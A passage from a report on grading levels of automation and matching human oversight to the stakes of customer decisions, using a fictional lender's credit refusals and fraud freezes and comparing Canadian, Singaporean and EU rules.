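Ten levels may also be more than most organisations can use. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the scale to research tools that help analysts explore data, and found only five of the ten levels in use. This is weak evidence about banks, because analysts normally stay at the screen while these tools run, so the highest levels are bound to be rare.

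### Four functions instead of one

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) keeps the idea of levels but applies it separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated in one function and hardly at all in another.

REsCUE, a tool for executive coaches, records the client's body language and picks out unusual behaviour without the coach's help. The coach then works out what the behaviour means and whether to ask about it. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) grades REsCUE at level 10 for gathering and analysing information, and at level 1 for deciding and acting. A single level for the whole tool would misdescribe half of what it does. A cockpit alarm that tells the pilot to "pull up!" is at level 4 for selecting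 a decision, because it proposes one action and leaves the pilot to take it.

The lender's referred applications have a similar profile. Software fetches the credit agency's report and calculates a score, an employee decides, and software sends the letter. Three of the four functions are almost entirely automatic, although the lender can truthfully say that a person makes the decision.

The profile also shows how a software error can affect a human decision. If the software retrieves the credit file of someone else with the same name, even a careful employee could refuse the applicant because of that other person's credit history. A grade for the decision alone wouldn't show this risk.

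The drawback of rating four functions on ten levels each is that it produces 10,000 possible profiles. An auditor who sorts forty decisions this way may end up with forty categories.

### In, on, over and out of the loop

Many company policies use "loop" terms instead of numbered levels. Usually, a person "in the loop" takes part in each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and can step in, and a system with people "out of the loop" runs without them. Authors disagree on what "over the loop" means. Some use it for a supervisor who watches a running system and can take control, which others would call "on the loop". Others use it for managers who set goals and limits but never see individual cases. An organisation that finds the phrase in a brochure should ask the supplier which meaning it intends.

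"Out of the loop" is ambiguous too. Wilson, Swana and colleagues note in *Humanwashing* (2026) that 1990s research on poor "out-of-the-loop" performance mainly studied people who had lost track of what a system was doing. In that sense, a reviewer who approves every refusal herself can still be out of the loop.

Wilson and colleagues trace the loop metaphor to remote-controlled machines. A sensor sent information to a controller, which sent instructions back to the machine, and engineers could extend this circuit to include a human operator. Credit decisions have no such circuit, because information arrives from an agency, an employer and a bank, and the outcome goes to the applicant.

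They also distinguish a loop that carries information from one that carries control. When a colleague promises to "keep you in the loop", you expect emails and probably won't have to do anything. A bank could send a manager an automatic message about every frozen account and truthfully say she is in the loop, even if she can't unfreeze any of them. Wilson and colleagues call this kind of language "humanwashing", after greenwashing.

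They suggest asking more concrete questions, such as whether the machine waits for a person's instruction before acting or acts unless someone stops it. They regard this as only one of many dimensions of how people and machines work together, and it does leave out a lot, including what the person can see. But staff can usually answer this question, and the answer has immediate consequences for the customer.

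### A necessary link or an outside corrector

Baum and Laux, who distinguish an approval gate from a veto, base their classification on that question. They call the role of a person at a gate "constitutive", meaning that the decision can't be made without her. The role of anyone "on the loop", such as a person with a veto, is "corrective", because she acts on the process from outside.

On the ten-level scale, the boundary falls between levels 5 and 6, because level 6 is the first at which the software can act without an employee's approval. If the lender handles its 4,000 proposed declines at level 4, an employee reads each suggestion and issues the refusal herself. At level 5, she clicks "approve" and the software issues the refusal. At level 6, the software issues it unless she stops it.

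A corrector can act at three different times:

- *Synchronous* correction can stop or change a particular outcome before it takes effect. It doesn't have to be quick. An employee who can stop tonight's refusal letters until nine tomorrow morning is a synchronous corrector.
- *Asynchronous* correction comes afterwards and changes how the system treats later cases. The analyst who reads a sample of refusals on Friday may get the model retrained, but Monday's applicants already have their letters.
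- *Anticipatory* correction comes beforehand. A manager might rule that the system may never cut a customer's limit by more than half. Baum and Laux count this as correction only if it concerns a live process in a particular setting and the manager can look at the results and revise the rule. A limit that nobody can revisit is part of the design.

Only a synchronous corrector can help cause an individual applicant's outcome. If an employee stops a refusal and approves the card, the customer has the card because of her. If she reads the file and lets the refusal stand, she has made no causal difference to the outcome, although Baum and Laux see some value in her vigilance because she would have stopped a faulty refusal.

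The level of oversight depends on the exact procedure, which terms like "batch review" and "human in the loop" don't specify. In one of their examples, Baum and Laux classify decisions "released only after batch review" as a form of synchronous correction. But they also hold that any mandatory sign-off is a gate, however routine. So if the batch can't be released without the reviewer's signature, the review seems to be a gate. If the batch is released at a set time whether or not anyone has looked at it, the reviewer has a veto.

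Whether a process has a human in the loop also depends on where the process begins and ends. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency before anyone could intervene. The driver is a necessary link for lane changes and an outside corrector for routes. If she can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes in advance, she is an anticipatory corrector for braking. There is therefore no useful single answer for the car as a whole, or for "card applications" as a whole.

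### What the reviewer can think without the system

Baum and Laux add a second dimension because cause and effect don't show whether a person's judgement is her own. In a *complementary* arrangement, the person could in principle reach the same judgement by independent means, like a judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own reading of the case. In a *hybrid* arrangement, the system shapes what the person perceives or how she reasons, so she couldn't reach the same judgement independently. Their clearest example is a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display.

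The difference is one of degree, and people can drift into hybrid work without noticing. Baum and Laux imagine a doctor who has supervised an intensive-care warning system for so long that her sense of which patients are in danger comes partly from the system. She relies on that sense even when she overrides an alert. A credit reviewer who has worked with a model's scores for ten years may be in the same position. Even when she rejects a score, she may judge the applicant partly by what she has learned from the model, which makes her a less independent check than her job title suggests.

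A person's roles can also conflict. An employee who must approve every decline is part of the process, so she is poorly placed to supervise it. If nobody else is available, Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer at another level, who could, for example, look for patterns across all her decisions.

### The case against a single number

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report on unmanned vehicles by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called studies of levels of autonomy "not particularly helpful" to designers and recommended that the department abandon them. The board thought that levels drew attention to the computer and away from how it works with its operator, and that they wrongly implied that a vehicle runs at one level for a whole mission. A drone may navigate by itself while a person controls its sensors, so it can operate at more than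 one level at once.

According to the Defense Science Board, many planners misread Sheridan's levels of automation as steps for engineers to progress through, when he had meant them as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) quotes Sheridan's later remark that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

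The criticism of using one level for a whole vehicle applies directly to customer decisions. The criticism that levels are treated as a ladder to climb applies less, because a bank that assigns automation levels to its refusals shouldn't be treating the top level as a target. The advisers wanted the military to use more autonomy, and they objected to levels partly because talk of them fed commanders' fears of uncontrolled machines. Their report therefore does not argue for closer human supervision.

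Shneiderman, a computer scientist, also objects that a single scale from human control to automation implies that more of one must mean less of the other. He treats them as two separate dimensions and argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both. A surgical robot, for instance, is highly automated and lets the surgeon make more precise cuts than she could by hand. An airbag is highly automated and gives nobody any control, which is appropriate because a crash happens too fast for a person to decide.

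His objection shows a gap in any scale of levels. Two lenders might both require an employee to approve each refusal. At one, the employee sees a score and two buttons. At the other, she can correct the applicant's income, exclude a former husband's debt, and see the recalculated result. Both lenders are at level 5 on the old scale, but the second employee has far more control, with no less automation.

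*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), which restates Shneiderman's framework, treats excessive human control and excessive automation as separate dangers. For example, if a branch manager can approve anybody on a hunch, applicants she doesn't warm to may lose out.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people operate complex systems, agree with fellow researcher Kaber that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in real settings. A level can record what a procedure requires of a reviewer, but whether she does it must be measured separately.

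### Why organisations still need a label

These objections would be decisive if levels were used only to design a system or predict how people will use it, but an organisation that has to account for its decisions can also use them for that. With a recorded level for each decision instead of a page of prose, an auditor can pull out every decision that takes effect without prior approval, and a director can check whether the number of such decisions has grown since last year.

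*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) replaces a single scale with eight dimensions of five levels each, including the scope of the AI's authority and the organisation's approach to human oversight. Two of the researchers had previously published a five-level scale for the use of AI in software engineering. After interviewing eighteen senior practitioners, including people who worked in retail banking and on insurance decision systems, the team concluded that a single scale hid more than it showed.

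The model by Bosch and colleagues can show, for example, that an organisation has given software a lot of authority without being able to trace what it does. But it allows 390,625 combinations, and Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that single scales are still used despite criticism largely because executives find them easier to understand. The interviews were about building software rather than refusing customers, so they don't show what a bank's auditors need. Still, a busy board is likely to prefer a single scale for the same reason.

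A sensible compromise is to use a short scale, apply it to one decision at a time, and record separately what the scale leaves out. Auditors can then use the label to find the relevant record. The scale has to be simple enough that two people grading the same process separately give it the same number.

### A scale with five levels

The scale below is an illustration devised for this report. No law or standard prescribes it, and an organisation may renumber or rename the levels as long as it keeps the definitions.

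| Level | Who decides | If the person does nothing | Nearest levels on the ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person decides unaided | The case waits | 1 |
| 1 | A person decides with information that a system has prepared | The case waits | 1 to 3, with automated information |
| 2 | A person must approve a system's recommendation | The case waits | 4 and 5 |
| 3 | The system decides unless a person vetoes the outcome | The outcome takes effect | 6 |
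| 4 | The system decides, and people check samples or complaints | The outcome takes effect | 7 to 10 |

*How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021) is a close precedent that also uses levels 0 to 4. At its level 2, the system suggests a configuration and the person approves or changes it. At level 3, the system goes ahead and the person can intervene at any time. That definition suits a data scientist, who can stop an analysis halfway and start again. For a customer, it matters more whether the person can intervene before the letter goes out, so the scale above uses that moment as the boundary between levels 3 and 4.

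To grade a decision, start with the question in the third column: what happens to the case if the person does nothing?

If the case waits for a person to decide, the level is 0, 1 or 2, depending on what the screen shows just before the decision. If it shows an outcome that the system proposes, the level is 2. If it shows only information that software has selected, summarised or scored, the level is 1. If software has done none of this, the level is 0, which is now rare in a large company.

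If the outcome takes effect even if nobody acts, the level is 3 or 4. It is 3 if a person on duty had the case in front of them, and time to stop it, before the outcome took effect. Otherwise, it is 4. For example, if letters go out at 2 a.m. and staff arrive at 9 a.m., the staff's power to veto them doesn't count.

The boundary between levels 1 and 2 causes the most arguments, because a bare score can amount to a recommendation. A score of 540 is just information if the employee has no instructions about how to use it. If the credit policy is to decline anyone below 620, the same score amounts to a recommendation to decline, even if the word "decline" isn't on the screen. One practical test is whether the organisation could count how often staff overrode the system. If it could, the system was indicating an outcome, and the level is 2.

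Timers can also change a process's level. Suppose an insurer requires an adjuster to approve every rejected claim, but its software issues the rejection automatically if she hasn't responded within ten days. The process looks like level 2 at first, but it is level 3 because the software can reject a claim without her approval. The grader should therefore check what eventually happens if the person never responds.

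Fraud holds are a common source of mistakes because they involve two decisions that staff tend to describe as one human decision. A bank's software freezes an account at once, and an employee must then decide whether to release it. Staff call this a human decision because no customer gets the account back without one. But the freeze is at level 4, even if someone looks at every frozen account the next day, because it takes effect before anyone can stop it. The release is at level 1 or 2, and the customer can't use the account to pay the rent until an employee acts.

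Waiting can harm the customer, as the freeze shows. An unanswered request at level 2 can do as much damage as a refusal at level 4, and the level number doesn't measure that harm. It therefore helps to record what the customer has while waiting, such as a working card, a blocked card or no card.

### Grading the lender's three streams

The fictional lender approves 14,000 applications a month automatically, proposes to decline 4,000 and refers 2,000 to staff. It has decided to send each refusal the next morning unless an employee on the evening shift stops it.

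For approvals, the customer receives a card with a credit limit if no employee does anything. Nobody sees the case beforehand, so the approval is at level 4. The limit is a separate customer decision, also at level 4.

If no employee acts on a proposed decline, the lender sends the letter in the morning. The evening shift has the cases on screen and several hours to stop the letters, so these decisions are at level 3. They would be at level 2 if the lender held each letter until someone confirmed it, and at level 4 if it sent the letters immediately and had someone read a sample on Friday. The same entry, "system proposes decline, staff review", could appear on the process chart in all three cases.

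The referrals have to be split into two groups. Staff decide 1,700 of them using documents and a score, and the system proposes no outcome. These applications wait until somebody acts, so they are at level 1, provided that the credit policy doesn't tell staff what to do at each score. The other 300 close automatically when no payslip arrives within fourteen days. Staff get no warning, so these are at level 4, although they began in the queue for human decisions.

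| Stream | Applications a month | If no employee acts | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approvals | 14,000 | The customer gets a card and a limit | 4 |
| Proposed declines | 4,000 | The refusal goes out the next morning | 3 |
| Referrals that staff decide | 1,700 | The application waits | 1 |
| Referrals that lapse | 300 | The system closes the application | 4 |

Suppose a regulator asks for the level of "the credit card system". The lender could give the most common level, 4, which applies to 14,300 of the 20,000 applications. That answer is accurate but hides the evening shift. The lender could answer "level 1, for difficult cases", which is true of 8.5% of applications. Or it could calculate an average of about 3.5, but no application is at that level. Averaging also treats the steps between levels as equal, and because the levels are ranks, there's no reason to think that the step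 from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 3 to 4.

A single label also misses changes. If the lender replaces the evening veto with a compulsory approval, 4,000 people a month can no longer be refused unless a person agrees. The label stays at 4 because that is still the most common level. It also stays at 4 if the lender later abolishes the evening shift.

Grading the declines as a separate entry shows both changes. It also answers much of the Defense Science Board's complaint, because the lender no longer assigns one level to the whole system. Shneiderman's complaint remains, so the entry needs a line on what the employee can see and change. For example, "Level 3; sees score and application form; can stop the refusal but can't correct the data" is quick to read and gives an auditor several things to ask about.

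### When approval is a formality

Lenders are most tempted to claim Level 2 because it is the highest level of automation that still requires a person to act before a decision affects the customer. But the level describes only how the lender has set up the process, not whether anyone reads the files.

Suppose the lender switches to compulsory approval and, according to the system's log, staff spent ten hours last month approving 4,000 refusals, or nine seconds each. No refusal could go out without their approval, so the grade is still 2. But the test in the EU and the UK is whether a person's involvement was real, and nobody can assess an application in nine seconds, so the decisions are probably solely automated in law. The case is even clearer if a supervisor approves all the queued refusals each Friday with a single click.

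The opposite mismatch can also occur. If an employee properly studies a refusal before letting it stand, the decision is at level 3 even though a person took part in it. An organisation that infers a decision's legal status from its level will therefore make both kinds of mistake.

Baum and Laux argue from such mismatches that a good corrector may protect people better than a gate that has become a formality. The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR suggests that a person must be part of the decision, and an inattentive employee who clicks "approve" might appear to satisfy that. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, which Baum and Laux read as requiring a corrector who is prepared and able to intervene. Their criticism of Article 22's wording is fair, but it is less fair to regulators, who already check whether the human involvement is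 meaningful.

If they are right, a company can't assume that moving from level 3 to level 2 makes its customers safer. Two employees who stop fifteen bad refusals an evening protect customers better than ten who approve everything. The register should therefore have one column for the level and another for the legal status, with the evidence for each. The nine-second approvals would be listed as "level 2, solely automated", and that odd combination would be a reason to investigate them.

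## Matching oversight to the level and the stakes

A shop's software that refuses a discount code and a bank's software that freezes a current account both make level 4 decisions, but the bank's customer has far more to lose. For each decision, the organisation therefore has to set the highest level of automation it will allow and the minimum oversight it will accept at that level.

The level of automation and the human oversight it needs both depend on the stakes, meaning the harm to customers if the decision is wrong. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) asks for more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts that lighter arrangements may be enough elsewhere. Agreeing with this principle is easier than defining high risk clearly enough that two people rating the same decision reach the same answer.

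### Rating the stakes

A rating should start from a realistic mistake, such as the software wrongly refusing a refund. Severity should be rated first, based on how much money the customer loses or whether they lose something they can't easily do without, such as a home, a bank account or medical cover. The severity rating should also account for vulnerable customers. The online supermarket should rate a suspended account by its effect on housebound customers, because an average over all customers would hide that effect.

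Raters can easily misjudge reversibility because they tend to consider whether the record can be corrected and forget the harm to the customer. A bank can unfreeze an account in seconds, but that doesn't undo a missed rent payment or the landlord's letter.

When a system affects many people, that is a reason to monitor it more closely, but not necessarily to have someone read every file. A careless employee might wrongly refuse a dozen applicants in a week, while a wrong setting in a model could wrongly refuse thousands in a month. The larger number doesn't make any single refusal worse.

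The speed of harm can be a reason for or against human review. If a wrong decision hurts the customer within minutes, a check next week is too late to prevent the harm. But waiting for review can also cause harm, as when a thief empties an account while the case sits in a queue. The rater should record how quickly harm follows from a wrong decision and how quickly it follows from no decision.

Scoring the five factors from 1 to 5 and adding them up can lead to stricter oversight for a nuisance than for a devastating mistake. A devastating and irreversible mistake that affects a few people slowly might score 5 for severity, 5 for reversibility and 1 for each of the other factors, a total of 13. A fast nuisance that affects a million people might score 2 for severity, 1 for reversibility, and 5, 2 and 5 for the others, a total of 15.

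A safer rule sets the tier by how severe the harm would be for the most exposed group the organisation can foresee, and raises it by one if nobody can repair the harm within a few days. Number and speed then determine procedural details, such as how often staff check a sample and how long a reviewer may take.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government has a much more elaborate rating. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to assess a system before using it on real clients, and the resulting impact level determines the safeguards. The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive doesn't bind companies, but a bank can still learn from it, partly because it also covers decisions that an official makes with the help of a score,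 summary or recommendation.

The department fills in the questionnaire in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points and cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision, its impact and the data. The score determines the level of impact, not the level of automation. A score of up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% is Level II (moderate), up to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

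The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* lists greater transparency, stronger senior accountability and better testing among the changes. In the table below, the peer review row follows the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The other rows follow its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for that amendment, so the adopted wording may differ.

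| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | System may decide alone; staff check quality and can override | As Level I | A person makes the final decision and reviews the system's output | As Level III |
| Notice | Plain-language notice in every service channel | As Level I | Notice also directs clients to the published explanation | As Level III |
| Explanation | Published account of how the system works | Also an individual explanation with every denial or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
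| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |

The boundary between Levels II and III matters most, because below it the system can refuse somebody without a person's involvement. From Level III up, a person must make the final decision, which rules out levels 3 and 4 on the five-level automation scale. The 2023 version of the directive had the same boundary, so it probably still applies after the amendment.

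Published assessments show the lower levels in use. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that prioritises active claims gave it 30 points and Level I. Under the earlier rules, Level I meant no notice, peer review or direct human involvement. The draft would have required at least telling claimants about the tool. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* put a prototype assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases at Level II.

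The scoring has weaknesses a company shouldn't copy. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation measures such as consultation, data quality and privacy. A department that earns at least 80% of those points has its risk score reduced by 15%. Suppose a project has 90 risk points, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which puts it at Level II. The department no longer needs a person to make the final decision, even though a wrongful refusal hurts the client just as much as before.

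Impact on clients also accounts for only 52 of the 169 points. A project with the worst possible answers on impact and no points elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II. This is an extreme case, since a system with such effects would probably also score points for handling sensitive data, but it shows how adding up the points can dilute the factor that matters most to the customer.

Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. A company would do better to choose the highest, so that the product team has a reason to find out the answer.

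The peer review is worth copying. Reviewers first check the department's answers against the evidence and confirm the impact level. A lender could do a simpler version by having someone outside the product team repeat the rating without seeing the first result.

### Singapore's matrix

The PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, voluntary guidance from Singapore's data protection regulator, is much simpler. It uses a four-cell matrix that rates the severity and probability of harm from a decision as "high" or "low".

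The organisation uses the matrix to choose between three kinds of human involvement. *Singapore's AI Governance Framework* (greentfrapp, 2019) summarises them from the first edition. A human in the loop keeps full control, and the system only makes suggestions. A human over the loop keeps partial control and can adjust the system's parameters. With a human out of the loop, the system has full control and nobody can override it.

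Rating severity and probability separately lets the matrix distinguish risks with the same expected cost. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 euros and a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 euros both have an expected cost of 10 euros, but they belong in different cells because the larger loss could mean a customer loses their home. High severity and high probability clearly favour a human in the loop, and two low ratings favour leaving the human out. Cells with mixed ratings need more judgement.

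The probability of error is hard to estimate for some of the decisions that matter most. A lender can count the approved customers who fail to repay, but it rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its estimate of wrongful refusals may be little more than a guess. For this reason, the rule above sets the tier without using probability. An organisation with good error data can still use probability to decide how large a sample to check.

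The second edition, from January 2020, added that organisations can consider the nature and reversibility of the harm and "operational feasibility". Feasibility is a fair consideration, because nobody can approve every card payment while the customer stands at the till, but it is also an easy excuse. Reading 4,000 refusals a month is feasible but expensive, and a lender that decides against it should record cost as the reason.

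Computer Weekly reports that DBS, a Singaporean bank, considered the matrix for its anti-money-laundering model and chose the human-over-the-loop approach, which left the model free to make decisions about transactions. This could be level 3 or level 4 on the five-level scale, depending on whether an employee can stop a wrong outcome in time.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by their intended purpose. Two of its high-risk categories directly concern companies' customers: systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Neither category covers motor insurance, refunds or suspended shopping accounts. The Act generally doesn't apply to rules that people wrote in full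 and software merely executes, such as an automatic refusal after a bankruptcy.

So the Act classes the invented lender's credit model as high-risk but not its fraud software, although a frozen account can hurt a customer more than a refused card. A company that used the Act's categories to rate the stakes of its decisions would supervise account freezes too lightly.

Adding a reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026), quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). A provider can claim an exemption for a system that only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work a person has already completed, and the kind of human involvement may help to prove this. But a system that profiles people can't be exempt under the Act, and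 scoring a person's creditworthiness is profiling.

In this respect the Act differs from Article 22 of the GDPR, which no longer applies once a person is meaningfully involved. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, a December 2024 journal article, treats the GDPR as the foundation and the Act as a response to the need for more comprehensive oversight where risks are high. All 20,000 of the lender's monthly applications pass through a high-risk system, including the 1,700 that staff decide themselves.

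Article 14 tells the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider builds some of them into the system and specifies others for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
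- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

For a credit model, the provider might supply a screen that shows which characteristics lowered the score, and a switch that suspends automatic refusals.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the lender, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The lender must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system endangers people's rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. The lender must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

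Neither article sets a maximum level of automation. A lender could automate refusals at level 4 and still comply with both articles if competent people monitored the model and could stop it. But Article 22 of the GDPR might prohibit those refusals, and the lender might itself decide that the stakes are too high for level 4.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a separate omnibus law on AI, which moved faster than the proposed changes to the GDPR. The European Parliament adopted its resolution on the law, *Simplification de la mise en œuvre des règles harmonisées concernant l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), on 16 June. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the change took effect on 27 July and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to credit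 and insurance, and the second to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

Systems already in service when the duties start will generally come under them only after a significant design change. A lender shouldn't rely on this exemption for long, since credit models need rebuilding as customers and the economy change.

### What financial supervisors expect

Financial supervisors expect institutions to do this kind of rating themselves. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, consulted in November 2025 on guidelines for managing AI risk. It proposed that financial institutions keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Higher-rated uses would need stronger controls, including human oversight. The proposals can change, so a bank in Singapore should work from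 the latest version.

In the MAS proposal, reliance is similar to the level of automation, and impact is similar to the stakes. The proposal also considers complexity, which the Canadian and Singaporean general models treat less prominently or leave out. Complexity is worth recording because a reviewer can check a short list of weighted characteristics far more easily than a model with thousands of interacting ones.

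The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. It explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, so it is relevant to motor pricing, claims handling and fraud detection. EIOPA expects an insurer to assess the risk of each use first and then choose proportionate measures, considering factors such as the customers affected and the system's autonomy. If an insurer can't fully explain a model, it can compensate with closer human oversight.

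That last idea needs caution, because a reviewer who can't tell why a model rejected a claim has little basis for disagreeing with the decision. More oversight helps only if the reviewer can judge the claim from other evidence, such as the repair invoice and photographs.

### A table of levels and procedures

The illustrative table below combines the rating rule with the five levels of automation. No law or supervisor prescribes it, and an organisation should replace the deadlines and sample sizes with its own. In the row for a decision's stakes, the cell for the highest level of automation that has a procedure gives the minimum oversight required.

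| Stakes | Level 0: person decides unaided | Level 1: system informs | Level 2: person must approve | Level 3: person can veto | Level 4: system decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: an annoyance, soon put right | Staff follow a written rule | Staff follow a written rule | One person approves, in batches if necessary | Staff can stop outcomes during working hours | Monthly sample and check of complaints |
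| Moderate: a limited loss, repairable within days | Staff record a reason | Staff record a reason | One person opens and approves each case | One-day hold; staff open cases near the cut-off | Fixed limits on the outcome; weekly sample. *Lender: approvals with small limits* |
| High: a serious loss that is repairable, or a limited one that isn't | Trained person uses written criteria; colleague checks a sample | Trained reviewer sees the underlying data and records reasons | Trained reviewer assesses every case before approving. *Lender: declines; approvals with large limits* | Not allowed | Temporary protective hold only; a person reviews it within two hours. *Lender: fraud freezes* |
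| Very high: a serious loss that isn't repairable | Two people decide | Two people decide separately | Two people approve, one before seeing the recommendation | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The law can impose a lower maximum level than the table does, but it can't justify a higher one. The table permits level 4 for the lender's small approvals, but in the EU each one still needs an exception under Article 22.

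The lender would have to replace its level 3 evening veto on refusals with approval of every refusal. Refused credit is a serious loss that the lender can repair by issuing the card, so the stakes are high and the table requires this approval. Reviewing 4,000 refusals a month at five minutes each would take about 333 hours.

A lender may reasonably object that someone refused a card can usually apply elsewhere, so the loss may be limited and not serious. If the lender accepts that argument, it should lower the rating, write down why, and have someone independent check it, rather than keep the high rating and quietly make an exception.

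### When an approval does harm

Approving credit can harm customers, even though they get what they asked for and complaints data will tend to make approvals look harmless. A credit score estimates whether the customer will repay, and some people repay by skipping meals or borrowing elsewhere. That harm won't show up in the lender's losses.

Suppose a customer earns 1,800 euros a month and spends 1,500 on rent, food and existing debts. If the minimum payment is 3% of the balance, a fully used credit limit of 1,000 euros costs 30 euros a month. A fully used limit of 5,000 euros costs 150, which is half of the customer's remaining income. The two approvals should be documented in separate rows, even if the same model makes both.

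The lender therefore needs a boundary between small and large limits. It could use a fixed amount, such as 1,000 euros, or a share of the customer's spare income. The fixed amount is easier to audit. The share is fairer, but the lender needs reliable figures for what customers spend.

Repeated increases can get around either boundary. Four automatic rises of 50% turn a limit of 1,000 euros into more than 5,000, although each might look moderate by itself. The lender should measure the total increase since a person last assessed whether the customer could afford the debt.

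A card issuer can also reduce the stakes instead of adding reviewers. The system could immediately issue every approved card with a limit of 1,000 euros, and a reviewer could decide on the rest of the requested limit within a few days. The customer has a working card in the meantime, and a mistake by the model can do less damage.

### Differences within a tier

An auditor can check a table like this quickly, without needing to understand the model. She picks a decision, reads its rating and level, and looks for evidence of the procedure listed in the matching cell. If a decision is rated high and runs at level 3 without an approved exception, she has found a fault.

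The drawback is that one row covers very different cases. Refusing someone a fourth credit card follows the same procedure as refusing someone the only card they could use to pay for a boiler repair. Rating each customer separately would be more precise, but also more intrusive and harder to audit.

A few triggers can identify many of the cases that need a specialist. The lender could send a case to one, whatever its tier, if the customer has reported a bereavement, is behind on essential bills or has asked for help with debt. The lender should also record the five individual ratings beside the tier, so that an auditor can see why two decisions have the same tier.

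Boundaries also give people a reason to stay just below them. If limits above 1,000 euros need a reviewer, a sales manager may set one at 990 instead. The lender can check for this by comparing the number of limits just under the boundary before and after it introduced the table. A sudden cluster there would suggest that staff are choosing limits to avoid review.

### Why a fast freeze can be safer

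Fraud freezes show a weakness in any rule that requires more human approval as stakes rise. In another invented example, the lender's software flags 100 accounts. Twenty of the flags are correct, and a thief would take 1,500 euros from each of those accounts. The other 80 accounts belong to honest customers.

If the software waits for a reviewer and 80% of the stolen money leaves before she reaches the case, thieves take 24,000 euros. If it freezes the accounts at once, it prevents that loss, but 80 honest customers can't use their accounts until someone unfreezes them. With a two-hour deadline for review, those customers lose at most 160 hours of access in total. If the freezes happen on Friday evening and staff return 60 hours later, the customers lose 4,800 hours.

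The freeze therefore qualifies for its cell only if the lender meets the deadline. Two hours without a card is usually a limited loss, even if the embarrassment of a declined payment can't be undone. A weekend without money for food or a train home can be a serious, irreversible loss, which would put the freeze in the bottom row, where level 4 isn't allowed. A bank that can't staff the review at night could, for example, block only the suspicious transfer and leave standing orders and a small daily card allowance in place.

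The bank's incentives are a further reason for a strict deadline. It often has to refund stolen money, so the 24,000 euros may be its own loss, while the wait harms the honest customers. If the fraud team reports only the losses it prevents, every additional freeze will look like a success. It should also report how many hours honest customers spent without their accounts.

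## How well people catch a system's errors

Each month, the invented lender's staff now open all 4,000 proposed declines before any refusal goes out. This protects applicants only if staff notice the declines that are wrong. Suppose 200 are wrong. Staff who catch 80% of them prevent 160 wrong refusals, and staff who catch 30% prevent 60. Staff may also overturn correct declines. If they overturn 5% of the 3,800 correct ones, 190 people get credit they may be unable to repay. A single accuracy figure combines these two kinds of mistake, so it helps to check in any study how many wrong outputs reviewers let through and how many correct ones they changed.

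### Which errors people notice

People catch some kinds of error far more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 American online crowdworkers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Participants saw each figure with its table and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

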